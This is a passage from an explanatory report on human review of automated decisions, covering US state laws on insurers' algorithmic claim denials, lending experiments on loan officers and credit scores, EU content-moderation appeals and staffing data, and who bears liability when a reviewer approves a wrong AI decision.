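| California SB 1120, in force since 2025 | A licensed clinician decides after considering the doctor's recommendation, the patient's history and individual circumstances | Can inspect the software |
| Texas SB 815, 2025 | An automated system may not make the decision, even partly | Can audit the use of the system at any time |
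| Maryland HB 820, 2025 | Software may not replace the clinician's role or deny care | Can inspect the software; insurers report whether they used it in denials |
| Arizona HB 2175, in force since July 2026 | The medical director reviews each denial individually, uses independent judgment and does not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation | No special reporting |

Washington's 2026 law on algorithmic denials belongs to the same family.

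Arizona's wording fits the Cigna case best. A doctor who signs 50 denials in ten seconds has not reviewed them individually, and the law does not mention AI, so it doesn't matter whether PxDx counts as an algorithm. In Texas, if software selects the claims and a doctor only signs, the software has arguably made part of the decision, which would make the arrangement illegal however long the doctor took. An insurer could answer that the software only sorts claims and the doctor decides.

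All these rules make a 1.2-second review hard to defend once someone knows about it, but finding out is difficult. An inspector who examines only the software will see how it matches codes but not how long the doctor spent on the case. The regulator could learn from Maryland's reports that an insurer uses software in its denials, and would then at least know where to ask questions. None of the four laws sets a minimum review time or requires insurers to report how long doctors spend on each case.

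A regulator could catch an extreme case from denial counts alone, without timestamps. Dopke's 121,000 denials in two months come to about 3,000 per working day, or less than ten seconds each if Dopke did nothing else for eight hours a day. Cigna already had that count on its monthly scorecards. If insurers had been required to report denials per doctor, the practice would have been exposed without a leak. Such a rule would not catch a doctor who spends five minutes on every file and still approves whatever the software proposes.

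State laws generally do not bind Medicare Advantage plans or employers that pay their workers' claims themselves, so they would not have applied to naviHealth's work for UnitedHealthcare. Since 2024, federal rules have required Medicare Advantage insurers to consider each patient's circumstances. CMS told Ross and Herman that a predicted length of stay cannot be the only basis for ending payment and that a clinician must reassess the patient first. A signature can make an insurer appear to comply, and CMS would have to request the doctor's activity log to learn whether anyone had opened the file.

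## Field experiments and enforcement cases in lending

People who are refused a loan usually apply elsewhere or give up, whereas patients whose insurer refuses a treatment often have a doctor who can help them appeal. The bank rarely learns whether it was wrong to refuse the loan.

### The cutoff and the errors nobody sees

A credit-scoring model uses information such as an applicant's debts and past repayments to estimate the risk of default. Many lenders approve applicants who score well above a cutoff, refuse those well below it and send the rest to a loan officer. At others, an officer sees the score and decides every application. American bankers call an officer's decision to approve someone below the cutoff a low-side override, and a decision to refuse someone above it a high-side override.

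Suppose a lender earns $100 on a loan that the borrower repays and loses $900 on one that defaults. It breaks even at a default risk of 10%. An applicant with a 20% risk would probably repay, but lending to such people loses an average of $100 each, so refusing them makes sense for the lender. It is a mistake to refuse someone whose true risk is 2% because their file contains a stranger's unpaid debt. The lender loses $80 in expected profit, and the applicant may end up without a car or a business.

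An officer who accepts a wrong refusal risks almost nothing, because refused applicants leave no repayment record, but one who overrides a refusal and approves the loan (a low-side override) may later have to explain a default. Costello, Down and Mehta (2019) note in *Machine + Man* that most research on officers' discretion also misses wrong refusals, because loan records don't show which rejected applicants would have repaid.

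A lender can look for wrong refusals by approving a random sample of the applicants it would normally refuse. With the figures above, lending to 200 applicants with a 20% risk of default would lose about $20,000, and about 40 of them would default, which could harm them too. The lender can also check whether refused applicants borrowed elsewhere and repaid, but that leaves out people whom every lender refused.

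### Paying loan officers to find bad loans

The most direct evidence that pay changes how carefully people check comes from India. In *Incentivizing Calculated Risk-Taking*, Cole, Kanz and Klapper (2011) recruited about 200 loan officers, half of whom had at least ten years' experience, and had them judge real small-business loan applications that a bank had already processed. In each session, an officer judged six files: four loans that borrowers had repaid, one that had defaulted and one application that the bank had refused. The officers made more than 14,000 decisions.

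The researchers randomly varied how they paid the officers from session to session. The table shows the payments per file in rupees and the share of loans that officers approved. A typical participant earned about 125 rupees an hour at the time.

| Pay scheme | Approved and repaid | Approved and defaulted | Refused | Repaid loans approved | Defaulted loans approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 20 | 0 | 10 | 78% | 72% |
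| Reward and penalty | 50 | −100 | 0 | 75% | 61% |
| Pay for volume | 20 | 20 | 0 | 87% | 81% |

Under the baseline scheme, officers were only 6 percentage points less likely to approve a bad loan than a good one. Paying for volume made them approve more of both and left the gap unchanged. The penalty widened the gap to 14 points, which is closer to what substantive review would produce. After statistical adjustment, officers facing the penalty were 11 points less likely to approve a bad loan than under the baseline. When the comparison is limited to the same officers and loans, the estimate falls to 6 points and could be due to chance.

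Cole and colleagues measured effort by how many sections of a file an officer opened, such as the balance sheet or the report of a site visit. Officers opened about five sections on average, and the penalty raised this by 0.4. In some sessions, officers had to pay 3 rupees for each section beyond the basic ones, and they spent about 2 rupees per file under the baseline and 3.2 under the penalty. An earlier analysis of the same experiment found that officers spent about as long on each file under the penalty as under the baseline, but 5% to 14% less time under schemes that rewarded lending without punishing defaults.

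Paying officers for volume did not clearly reduce the number of sections they opened. They still refused 16% of applications, even though they would have earned the most by approving every file unread. Cole and colleagues suggest that they cared about their reputations. Differences between officers mattered more than pay. Officers at the 75th percentile opened about 45% more sections than those at the 25th.

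The penalty raised the profit on approved loans by roughly 3% of the size of a typical loan. However, officers worked harder only when they were paid immediately. When the researchers delayed payment by three months, officers no longer spent extra on information. A real bank would find this incentive hard to reproduce, because it has to wait about three months or longer to see which loans go bad. The stakes were also unusually high. On a single file, an officer received 150 rupees more for approving a good loan than a bad one, which is more than an hour's wage. The bonus that made no difference in the experiment on emissions figures was far smaller.

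Even with these incentives, the officers made the correct decision on only 64% of files, while approving everything would have been correct about two-thirds of the time. That comparison is a little unfair, because the defaulted loans had all looked good enough for the bank to approve, and some borrowers default through bad luck that no file could reveal. The researchers also had to count as a mistake every approval of an application that the bank had refused, although nobody knows whether those applicants would have repaid.

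The files contained no AI recommendation, so the experiment shows how pay affects checking in general but not whether it makes people more willing to contradict an AI.

### Expecting a score

In *The Incentive Effect of Scores*, Paravisini and Schoar (2015) tested what happens when a bank first gives its staff credit scores for loan applicants. They studied BancaMia, a Colombian bank that lends small sums to businesses that seldom have audited accounts. A loan officer visits the business, for example to count a restaurant's customers at lunchtime, and then discusses the application with the branch manager and one or two credit specialists. If this committee cannot agree, it refers the case to a regional manager or sends the officer back for more information.

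For four months, the researchers randomly assigned 1,421 applications at eight branches to three groups. The committee decided the first group without a score and saw the score from the start for the second. For the third, it made a provisional decision, knowing that it would see the score immediately afterwards, and could then change its decision. The score used only information already in the file.

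Committees without a score spent an average of 4.7 minutes on an application and reached a decision in 89% of cases. With a score, they spent about 46 seconds longer and left roughly 40% fewer cases undecided. In one group, committees made a provisional decision before seeing the score. About three-quarters of the increase in decisions in this group came at that stage, although this estimate is imprecise. Committees almost never changed a provisional decision after seeing the score.

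Expecting a score therefore seems to have made people use what they already knew. They may have wanted to avoid looking careless when it appeared, or felt safer making a difficult decision that the score might support. For a bank that already uses AI, this suggests that officers should record their own view before they see the AI's score. The committee members would then at least have something to compare it with, like the video raters who noticed large errors in the AI's scores.

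Committees reached more decisions, but it is not clear that they made better ones, because default rates did not differ significantly between the three groups. When Paravisini and Schoar compared the eight branches with similar branches that had no scores, the default rate was 1.2 percentage points lower in the eight branches, but this result is only weakly significant. The experiment also provides little evidence about wrongful refusals, because committees without a score rejected only 0.3% of the applications they decided. Loan officers had already filtered out most weak applicants in the field, and the bank kept no record of them.

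### Letting lenders adjust the AI

The Colombian experiment introduced a score into decisions that humans were already making. Costello, Down and Mehta instead studied lenders that already relied on a machine and gained more freedom to depart from its recommendations. The 428 lenders were companies that let business customers pay for goods later. They used Credit2B, a service whose neural network predicts whether a customer will pay on time and recommends a credit limit.

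At the end of November 2018, Credit2B gave a randomly chosen half of the lenders a slider for raising or lowering the recommended limit. Many of these lenders' employers restricted departures from the recommendation and required a Credit2B report in the file before approving credit. Moving the slider changed the report, so lenders could use their own judgment and still file a report that matched the limit they chose.

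Lenders with the slider departed about 18% further from the recommendations than the others did, but they did not lend more in total. They made many small cuts and fewer but larger increases, so they used their discretion partly to find good customers whom the model had undervalued. Reviewers who look only for reasons to refuse would miss these customers.

Over the next three months, the customers of lenders with the slider paid more reliably and had better credit scores than those of the other lenders. Costello and colleagues found this improvement only among private companies with no public accounts or social media presence. Where several lenders competed for a customer, the slider led to worse credit risks but larger orders. Some overrides that looked like mistakes by the model's standard may have been deliberate, since a supplier can accept late payment in return for more sales.

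The results may not apply to consumer loans, and Costello sat on Credit2B's advisory board. The average lender had more than 7,000 customers, so spending one minute a month on each would take about 117 hours. The results suggest that a supplier would do better to spend that time on the few customers about whom it knows something the model does not.

*The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) found that loan officers at a company lending to small businesses added more profit to the AI's recommendations when they used more soft information, meaning impressions and local knowledge that are hard to put into numbers, and less when their interests conflicted with the company's. In *Rise of the Machines*, an American car lender randomly assigned applications to its usual human process or to an algorithm. The algorithm's loans earned 10.2% more profit and had 6.8% lower default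 rates. People did about as well as the algorithm on simple, low-risk loans but much worse on risky and complex ones. Together, the studies suggest that human review of difficult cases helps when the reviewer has extra information and no reason to ignore it.

### Why banks restrict overrides

Banks commonly require officers to give a written reason for overriding the score and to get a manager's approval for larger departures. They also track how often each officer overrides it. If officers approve too many people below the cutoff, the bank no longer knows how much risk it is taking. The officers may be helping friends, chasing a sales bonus or giving in to a persistent customer.

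These rules also make wrong refusals harder to correct, because they add work to each override. A bank could ask for equally detailed reasons when an officer confirms a doubtful refusal, but this would take time, and the officer could copy the same sentence into every file.

Forbidding overrides does not remove discretion either. Paravisini and Schoar cite research by Berg, Puri and Rocholl on a lender that paid loan officers by volume and based decisions solely on the score. The officers distorted the information they typed into the computer, which the override rate alone would not have revealed.

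Discretion can also favour some groups. Suppose 100 white and 100 Black applicants score just below a cutoff, and officers approve 30 of the white applicants and 15 of the Black ones. Each of the 45 overrides may have a plausible written reason, such as a steady job or a long relationship with the bank. The problem appears only when someone compares the groups and checks whether the 85 rejected Black applicants had similar reasons in their favour. US regulators' fair-lending examination procedures therefore treat unclear rules on overriding credit scores as a warning sign of discrimination.

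### Whether a consistent score is fairer

Two applicants with the same data get the same score, regardless of who is on duty or what the applicants look like. The slides for *Rise of the Machines* cite several studies in which automation reduced discrimination. In one, Bartlett and colleagues (2019) found that online mortgage lenders' algorithms charged Black and Latino borrowers more than comparable white borrowers, but the difference was about 40% smaller than at face-to-face lenders.

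A consistent credit score can still be inaccurate. Blattner and Nelson (2021) found that American credit scores predict default less accurately for minority and low-income applicants, partly because these applicants' credit files contain less information. A loan officer may be able to correct for this by asking for rent receipts. *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (ASU News, 2026) describes an experiment by Tian Lu of Arizona State University in which loan officers made fairer and more accurate decisions when encouraged to question the AI's recommendations.

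Both arguments can be right, because they concern different overrides. Discretion is more likely to make lending fairer when officers use it to add missing facts than when they rely on a general impression of the applicant. A bank can find out which kind of override its officers are making by comparing overrides across groups and tracking how approved borrowers repay, though it will still know little about how the people it refused would have repaid.

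A settlement in Massachusetts shows that human bias and automated scoring are hard to separate. In July 2025 the student lender Earnest agreed to pay $2.5 million to settle the state attorney general's allegations of unfair underwriting. The attorney general said Earnest had trained a model on arbitrary human decisions and had not tested its models for discriminatory effects. One model used the average default rate at an applicant's college, which allegedly disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants. A separate rule automatically refused applicants who did not have at least a green card.

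The case was settled, so no court tested these claims. But a loan officer checking one file at a time would be unlikely to notice the faults they describe. A college's default rate looks like an ordinary financial fact, and its effect on a group becomes visible only across thousands of applications. The settlement therefore requires Earnest to test its models and improve how it governs them.

### A European right to ask for a human

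In 2025 Hamburg's data protection authority fined a financial company €492,000 for breaking its duty to inform customers. The company's software had refused credit cards to several customers with good credit ratings, and the company did not adequately explain the decisions when they asked why. The fine does not establish that each refusal was wrong. The case arose because these customers had reason to doubt the result and kept asking, whereas someone with a mediocre credit history might have assumed that the software was right.

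The EU's 2023 Consumer Credit Directive, which applies from 20 November 2026, gives more borrowers a way to challenge such refusals. It covers most consumer loans of up to €100,000, including many "buy now, pay later" offers. If a lender uses automated processing of personal data to assess whether someone can repay, that person can demand human intervention, which includes a clear explanation of the assessment, a chance to give their own view, and a review of both the assessment and the decision. The lender must tell them about these rights.

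The right to human review under the EU's 2023 Consumer Credit Directive applies whenever the credit assessment "involves" automated processing, so a lender cannot avoid a review by having an officer sign the first refusal. Article 22 of the GDPR covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, which is why the SCHUFA case depended on how closely banks followed the score.

The employee carrying out the review needs to understand the main reasons for the result, consider new information and be able to get the decision changed. A bank that buys its scores may have trouble explaining them. But in February 2025, in a case about a woman refused a €10-a-month phone contract, the CJEU ruled that people are entitled to an intelligible explanation of how an automated assessment used their data. A company that claims some details are trade secrets must let a court or regulator decide how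 much to disclose.

The directive does not say how long a review should take, require a different employee from the one who made the first decision, or entitle the applicant to a loan. It does bar lenders from tying the pay of staff who assess creditworthiness to the number or proportion of applications they accept, which is one of the incentives that Cole, Kanz and Klapper tested. This rule should discourage reckless approvals. But it does not stop lenders from setting daily quotas for closing complaints, and employees can usually close a complaint fastest by confirming the refusal.

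## Platform reports and moderators' accounts

Social media platforms handle far more complaints than banks do. TikTok alone logged 15.4 million under the Digital Services Act in the second half of 2025, as Maynard reports in *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*. The Act requires humans to take part in deciding these complaints.

### From flag to appeal

Software checks posts on Facebook for copies of material that Meta has already banned, and AI estimates whether new material breaks a rule. The AI can then remove the post, show it to fewer people, leave it alone or send it to a moderator. Posts that seem most harmful or are spreading fastest go to the front of the moderators' queue, according to Meta's *Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025). Users can also report posts.

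EU law does not require a person to take part in this first decision. The platform must give the user its reasons, and the user can complain free of charge. Under Article 20(6) of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022), qualified staff must supervise decisions on complaints, and platforms may not make those decisions "solely on the basis of automated means". As in Article 22 of the GDPR, "solely" does not specify how much the person must do, so a moderator who spends three seconds confirming the software's proposal arguably satisfies that wording.

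A user who loses can go to court or to a certified dispute body, whose decisions do not bind the platform.

Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA* reports the European Commission's preliminary finding that Meta's system for challenging moderation decisions breaches the Digital Services Act. One of the Commission's objections was that users could not explain their appeal or attach evidence. Without a way to do so, users cannot point to the mistake, so review on appeal loses much of its advantage.

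### Who decides first

The table, calculated from Meta's figures, shows Facebook's removals of ordinary posts in the EU between January and June 2025. Some of the restored posts relate to complaints from an earlier period.

| Reason for removal | Posts removed | Removed automatically | Complaints | Restored, as a share of complaints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 10.9 million | 99% | 389,000 | 27% |
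| Nudity and sexual activity | 2.9 million | 94% | 396,000 | 55% |
| Bullying and harassment | 1.4 million | 15% | 312,000 | 17% |
| Hateful conduct | 0.9 million | 49% | 197,000 | 12% |
| Violence and incitement | 0.7 million | 11% | 120,000 | 16% |
| All reasons | 23.8 million | 81% | 2.25 million | 35% |

Moderators make most of the decisions that depend on context, such as whether a remark is a threat or a joke. Meta rarely reverses these decisions on appeal. This may be because the first moderator was usually right, or because the second applied the same rule and missed the same things. Software's mistakes about nudity are probably easier to recognise, since a reviewer can see whether a photo shows a nipple.

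Platforms must also send a record of each moderation decision to a public EU database, but its labels are poor evidence of whether a person reviewed the decision. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) compares 630 million of these records with the platforms' own reports for the second half of 2025. TikTok labelled 91% of its decisions fully automated. Facebook and Instagram labelled none fully automated, although Meta's reports describe extensive automation. Pinterest labelled 99% of its decisions partly automated in the database but reported very high levels of full automation elsewhere. X labelled almost every decision as human but usually acted on the day the post appeared, a combination that Trujillo and colleagues consider implausible.

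Some of the confusion may be unintentional. If a moderator bans one image and software then removes 10,000 copies, a platform could reasonably describe those removals as human, automated or both. A regulator who wants to know how many posts people examined would need a separate count.

### Moderators per language

Across Facebook and Instagram, Meta listed 3,045 reviewers for Spanish, 343 for Italian, three for Estonian, one for Maltese and none for Irish. Another 4,600 worldwide handle material such as nudity, which usually requires no knowledge of a particular language. The Media Leader's *Social platforms’ ‘language blind spots’ in content moderation bring brand safety concerns* describes a study that found 16 million EU users of X have no moderator for their national language.

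Meta's figures show no clear link between having few moderators in a language and making more mistakes. Facebook later restored 24.7% of the posts it had removed automatically in Maltese, 23.1% in Italian and 6.3% in Irish. Meta had no Irish-speaking reviewer, so the low Irish figure may mean that few people complained or that nobody could recognise the errors. Meta warns that it does not restore every post removed in error, and that some of the posts it restores were not removed in error.

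### How complaints turn out

Users have appealed 165 million decisions through platforms' own complaint systems since the Digital Services Act took effect, and platforms reversed 30% of them, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). Rates vary widely between platforms, with TikTok reversing 46.2% and YouTube 9.6% in the second half of 2025. YouTube may make fewer mistakes, or its reviewers may defer more to the first decision. YouTube also imposed 1.5 million suspensions for "manifestly unfounded complaints", Maynard found, which gives users a reason to hesitate before appealing.

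TikTok's reversal rate and its statement, quoted by Social Media Today, that 97.6% of its automated decisions in the same period were "confirmed as correct" can both be true. TikTok reversed about 7.1 million decisions, less than 3% of the 259 million actions it reported taking on its own initiative. But if "confirmed" only means that nobody reversed the decision, the 97.6% includes every wrong removal that the user did not appeal.

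A reversal rate of 46% makes it unlikely that staff automatically confirm the first decision. But it doesn't prove that people did the checking, because a second program could have proposed most of the reversals.

TikTok's figures allow only a rough upper limit on the average time moderators spend per complaint. It had about 3,670 moderators for the EU in the second half of 2025. If each worked 1,000 hours in those six months, did nothing but decide complaints, and had no help from anyone else, they would have averaged about 14 minutes per complaint. But moderators also examine flagged and reported posts, and TikTok's reports do not give the share of their time spent on complaints. If it were a tenth, the average would be 86 seconds.

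Snap's *Transparency Report* (2026) puts the median time from a user's report to enforcement on Snapchat at about one minute in the second half of 2025. That includes any time the report spent waiting, so in half of these cases any moderator involved had at most about a minute to review it. Snap attributes the speed to better prioritisation and automation. The figure excludes reports that led to no action.

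### Accuracy as agreement

Platforms' reports contain little about how managers judge moderators, so the best evidence comes from the moderators themselves. In 2019 the journalist Casey Newton described in The Verge how Cognizant, a contractor for Facebook, ran a moderation site in Phoenix. One moderator there handled up to 400 posts a day and spent less than 30 seconds on each. He had no formal quota, but managers asked for an explanation when his daily total fell into the 200s.

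In a 2021 lawsuit against TikTok and its parent company, the moderator Candie Frazier alleged that moderators had at most 25 seconds per video and watched three to ten videos at once. That limit would give a moderator even less chance to look for context than a hurried patent examiner has.

Cognizant measured accuracy by having a quality auditor recheck 50 or 60 of the Phoenix moderator's roughly 1,500 weekly decisions. Facebook employees then rechecked some of the auditor's work. The moderator told Newton that the score was meaningless because a decision to allow an obvious heroin sale would count as correct if the auditor also allowed it.

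Facebook's contract for another Cognizant site, in Tampa, set an accuracy goal of 98%. If auditors check 50 of a moderator's decisions each week, that allows one disagreement. A moderator who correctly leaves up two sarcastic posts that the auditor reads literally would score 96% and miss the target. It is then safer for the moderator to guess what the auditor will think next time. Even a moderator who agrees with auditors 98% of the time would miss the target in about one week in four by chance.

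There is still a good argument for scoring agreement. Users have a right to expect the same rule to apply whichever moderator gets their post, and thousands of moderators following their own consciences would decide similar posts differently. The Phoenix moderator was offended by a post saying that autistic people should be sterilised, but he applied the rule correctly by leaving it up, because autism was not a protected characteristic under Facebook's policy. If the rule was bad, Facebook needed to hear that from its moderators, but an agreement score gives them no reason to raise it.

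Such a score therefore measures consistency better than it measures the catch rate. It can reveal a moderator who clicks at random, but not a mistake that the moderator and auditor share. Meta also trains its AI on moderators' decisions, so the software that flags later posts can learn a shared mistake.

### What outside reviewers find

Appeals Centre Europe, a certified dispute body independent of the platforms, judges whether they followed their own rules. It made more than 10,200 decisions between April 2025 and March 2026, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026).

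| Type of dispute, where the body saw the content | Platform's decision overturned |
|---|---|
| Platform left a post up | 63% |
| Platform removed a post | 52% |
| Platform suspended an account | 35% |
| All types | 59% |

These overturn rates, like those for insurance appeals, are not error rates, because people choose whether to complain. Nearly half of the decisions in the table concern posts that users had reported as hate speech and platforms had left up. Three campaign groups brought more than 1,000 of the cases and won 68% of them. A Slovak group that collects clear examples of hate speech will naturally win more often than an average user.

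The results show that the platforms' own complaint systems let many clear violations through. When users complained that Facebook had left a post up, Meta removed it in only about 10% of cases, whereas it restored posts in 35% of complaints about removals. Appeals Centre Europe sided more often with people who wanted a post taken down. The gap suggests where a sample of rejected complaints would be worth rechecking, but it doesn't measure Meta's error rate because the two sets of cases differ.

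In 72% of its decisions, the dispute body ruled for the user by default because the platform had not supplied the content. Meta provided the relevant post in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 disputes about suspended accounts. Including the defaults, platforms lost 88% of all cases. Such defaults probably explain much of the 85.5% loss rate that Maynard calculates for all dispute bodies in the second half of 2025, so that rate may largely reflect missing content rather than moderation errors.

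Platforms do not always implement decisions in the user's favor. Meta reported implementing the decision in 32% of Facebook disputes in the first half of 2025. In the second half of 2025, the dispute bodies received only about one case for every 3,000 complaints that platforms decided, so a moderator who wrongly rejects a complaint has little reason to fear them.

### Replacing moderators with AI

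Euronews (2024) reported that TikTok had 6,354 moderators for the EU in the first half of 2024. By the first half of 2026 it had 3,738, a drop of 41%. In those six months TikTok removed about 104 million uploads, 94.1% of them without human review, according to Social Media Today.

In 2025 TikTok planned to close its moderation team of about 150 people in Berlin, where staff went on strike, and to cut hundreds of jobs in Britain. The company said it was concentrating the work in fewer locations and that better technology made moderation faster and spared people from seeing graphic material. Unions replied that the AI was not ready. TikTok's *Q3 2025 Quarterly Safety Report* says the company was also testing large language models to improve accuracy and speed.

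Social Media Today reports that Meta's EU moderation staff fell from about 7,700 in its March 2026 report to 5,900 in the next one. In March 2026 Meta announced that it would use AI for more of the work and rely less on contractors. It argued that AI is better suited to repetitive review of graphic posts and to scams, where offenders keep changing their tactics. People would still handle the most serious decisions, such as appeals against account closures and reports to the police.

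This division of labour is sensible if the remaining moderators get more time for hard cases, but the staffing figures don't show that they do. A company could just as easily cut jobs in proportion to the easy work and keep the same targets for those who remain, although their average case would be harder.

Claims that the AI is accurate enough are hard to compare. Platforms have to report recall, the share of violations that their software detects. The values that Trujillo and colleagues list range from 0.15% for YouTube's user content to almost 99% for X, so the platforms are almost certainly not measuring the same thing.

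### When opening a file changes the law

In US cases involving child sexual abuse material, whether a platform employee viewed the file can matter legally. Platforms must report such material to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) when they become aware of it, and NCMEC passes the reports to the police. Platforms do not have to search for the material or open the files that their software flags.

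In 2015 Google's software flagged four images attached to an email from Luke Wilson because their digital fingerprints matched images that Google employees had classified as abuse. Google reported Wilson's files without anyone at the company opening them, and a police officer then opened them without a warrant. American police may generally repeat a search that a private party has made, as long as they do not go beyond it.

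In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), a federal appeals court in California ruled that the officer had gone further than Google and violated the Constitution. It overturned Wilson's federal conviction, although a state court had upheld a separate conviction based on the same images. Two other federal appeals courts have allowed police to open matched files without a warrant because a match makes the content virtually certain. A third agreed with the *Wilson* court in 2024 but allowed the evidence because the police had acted in good faith.

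Where *Wilson* applies, the police don't need a warrant to view a reported file if an employee opened it before reporting it, which can bring help to a child sooner. The platform pays for the employee's time and for any psychological harm, while the police and the child benefit. A company that considers only its own costs will report the match without opening the file. The government can't easily solve this by ordering employees to look, because that may count as a government search and need a warrant.

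The labour cost of human review would not be prohibitive by itself. Snap sent NCMEC about 1.64 million pieces of media in the second half of 2025. Viewing each for ten seconds would take about 4,600 hours, or five people working full-time for six months. But each reviewer would see more than 300,000 images or videos of apparent abuse.

The *Wilson* rule rewards even a brief look at the file, but the viewer can still misjudge it. In 2022 Kashmir Hill reported in The New York Times on a father who had photographed his son's infected genitals for a doctor. Google's software flagged the photos, and a human reviewer who did not have the medical explanation confirmed the flag. The police cleared the father, but Google refused to restore his account.

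### What more human review would cost

Moderators can suffer lasting harm from what they see. In 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to American moderators who said the work had traumatised them. Reviewing every violent video more slowly and carefully would expose moderators to it for longer, so they benefit from being spared material that software can identify reliably.

Delay also does harm, because a threat or a video of an attack can reach thousands of people while it waits for a moderator. Removing posts before reviewing them avoids this, but it silences users who did nothing wrong until a moderator checks their case.

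Human review of every video TikTok removes would be expensive but possible, unlike human review of every upload. TikTok removed 175 million videos worldwide in the last quarter of 2025, about 0.5% of uploads, according to Business Cafe's *TikTok releases Q4 2025 Community Guidelines Enforcement Report*. That implies about 35 billion uploads. If each reviewer worked 500 hours in the quarter, spending ten seconds on every upload would take about 195,000 people, and spending a full minute on every removed video would take about 5,800.

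Checking every automated decision would still be a poor use of most moderators' time. Suppose a check takes one minute, costs 33 cents and always finds the error. If 2.4% of automated decisions are wrong, as TikTok's precision figure implies, checking all of them costs about $14 per error found. Checking only complaints, of which 46% succeed, costs about 72 cents per error. This is a strong economic argument for having people review only appeals, but doing so would miss errors affecting people who never complain. A platform could spend part of the savings on rechecking a random sample of uncontested decisions, including decisions to leave posts up.

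## Evidence on who pays when an approved decision is wrong

How much a firm will spend on checking depends on the share of the loss it bears when a wrong decision gets through (*s* in the economic model). Courts and legislatures largely set that share. They can make the reviewer, the reviewer's employer or the AI supplier compensate the person harmed. Otherwise, the patient, borrower or user bears the loss.

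### Four places to put the loss

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that the cost of an accident should fall on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply, because that gives them a reason to prevent the next one. This works only if that person can pay, since someone with $50,000 in savings has no more to lose from a $5 million judgment than from a $50,000 one.

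| Who bears the loss | What they can change | Ability to pay | Likely side effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | Attention to each case, within the time available | Low without insurance | Agrees with the AI or orders extra tests for self-protection |
| Employer | Staffing, quotas, choice of software, audits | Usually high | Raises prices or avoids risky customers |
| AI supplier | Error rate, testing, warnings, what the screen shows | From very high to almost none | Uses contracts to pass the loss back to customers |
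| Affected person | Evidence supplied, decision to appeal | Usually low | Nobody else gains from checking |

Suppose an insurer handles 100,000 cases a year with an AI that errs in 2% of them, and each uncaught error costs a patient $10,000. As in the earlier example, a doctor's check takes ten minutes, costs $25 and catches 70% of errors. Checking every case costs the insurer $2.5 million and prevents $14 million of harm. If the supplier can also halve the error rate by spending $1 million on testing, that prevents another $3 million of harm. Both measures are worth their cost, but the reviewers can't carry out either on their own.

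Before the supplier's improvement, the reviewers would miss 600 errors a year even if they checked every case as well as they could. About eight full-time doctors could do this work. If they had to pay for every missed error, each would owe roughly $720,000 a year, more than twice what the insurer pays for their time. Under negligence law, they would pay only if they were careless, but a court would then have to decide how much care a reviewer with a quota could have taken.

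The employer is usually the best party to hold liable first, because it decides how long a review takes and can buy insurance. Many legal systems already make employers pay for harm caused by their staff's carelessness. According to *Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare*, most legal experts consider a radiologist who confirms or rejects an AI's suggestion responsible for the final decision. But an injured patient may also be able to sue the hospital.

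A supplier sees failures at many hospitals and can correct them all at once. But it cannot stop a hospital from giving reviewers only forty seconds per decision, and a hospital that never pays for errors has less reason to allow more time. American courts have long held that drug and device makers can usually fulfil their duty to warn patients by warning the doctor. If courts apply the same reasoning to AI, having a human reviewer will protect the supplier from some lawsuits, even if the review is cursory.

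Whether any company pays matters more than which company pays first. A hospital and a supplier can agree in a contract to share losses, and each can insist that the other take precautions, but the patient has no part in that negotiation. Social media users are in a similar position. In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects platforms from most lawsuits over what they leave up or remove, so users bear most of the loss from a moderator's mistake.

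### Scapegoats and professional independence

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that the person nearest an automated system can absorb the blame for its failure, which protects the system and the company behind it. The title refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish's examples include the operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the pilots of an Air France flight that crashed in 2009. In both cases, people had to take over from automation that had given them confusing information.

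In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Arizona. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking at a phone. Investigators blamed Vasquez's inattention but also criticised Uber for supervising its drivers weakly and failing to guard against their growing complacency. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, while Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Vasquez was careless, but the job Uber had created was to watch a car that almost never needed help.

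A company that can blame a reviewer may even save money by using a bad one. Suppose it pays $6 million a year to the victims of 600 errors. If it can persuade courts that its reviewers alone are at fault, it saves most of that sum, because the reviewers cannot pay. It can then give reviewers less time per case without paying for the extra errors that result.

Many professionals want to remain personally responsible for their decisions because this gives them a reason to refuse an employer's orders. A doctor who could lose a licence for signing denials without reading them can tell a manager about that risk, which any replacement would also face. In 1997 an Arizona appeals court ruled that the state medical board could discipline an insurer's medical director over a refusal to approve a gallbladder operation. If only the insurer could be punished, a medical director might treat the decision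 as the insurer's business matter.

This defence of personal duty is convincing where professionals can refuse, as when doctors have a shared licence to protect and could work elsewhere, but it is weak for a content moderator on a short contract. The law can also match the duty to what the reviewer controls. A doctor can always refuse to say they examined a file they never opened, but cannot add ten minutes to a schedule. Punishing the doctor for the false statement and making the employer pay for the lack of time would preserve the doctor's independence without making them a scapegoat.

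### Mock jurors and radiologists

When an American patient sues a doctor, a jury may decide whether the doctor was careless. In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, Bernstein and colleagues (2025) asked 1,334 American adults to imagine such a case, in which a radiologist had missed either a brain bleed or a lung cancer. They randomly varied what they told participants about AI. The table shows the share who sided with the patient.

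| What participants learned | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| The radiologist used no AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI also missed the problem | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI also missed it, with its error rate | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI flagged the problem | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI flagged it, with its error rate | 48.8% | 73.1% |

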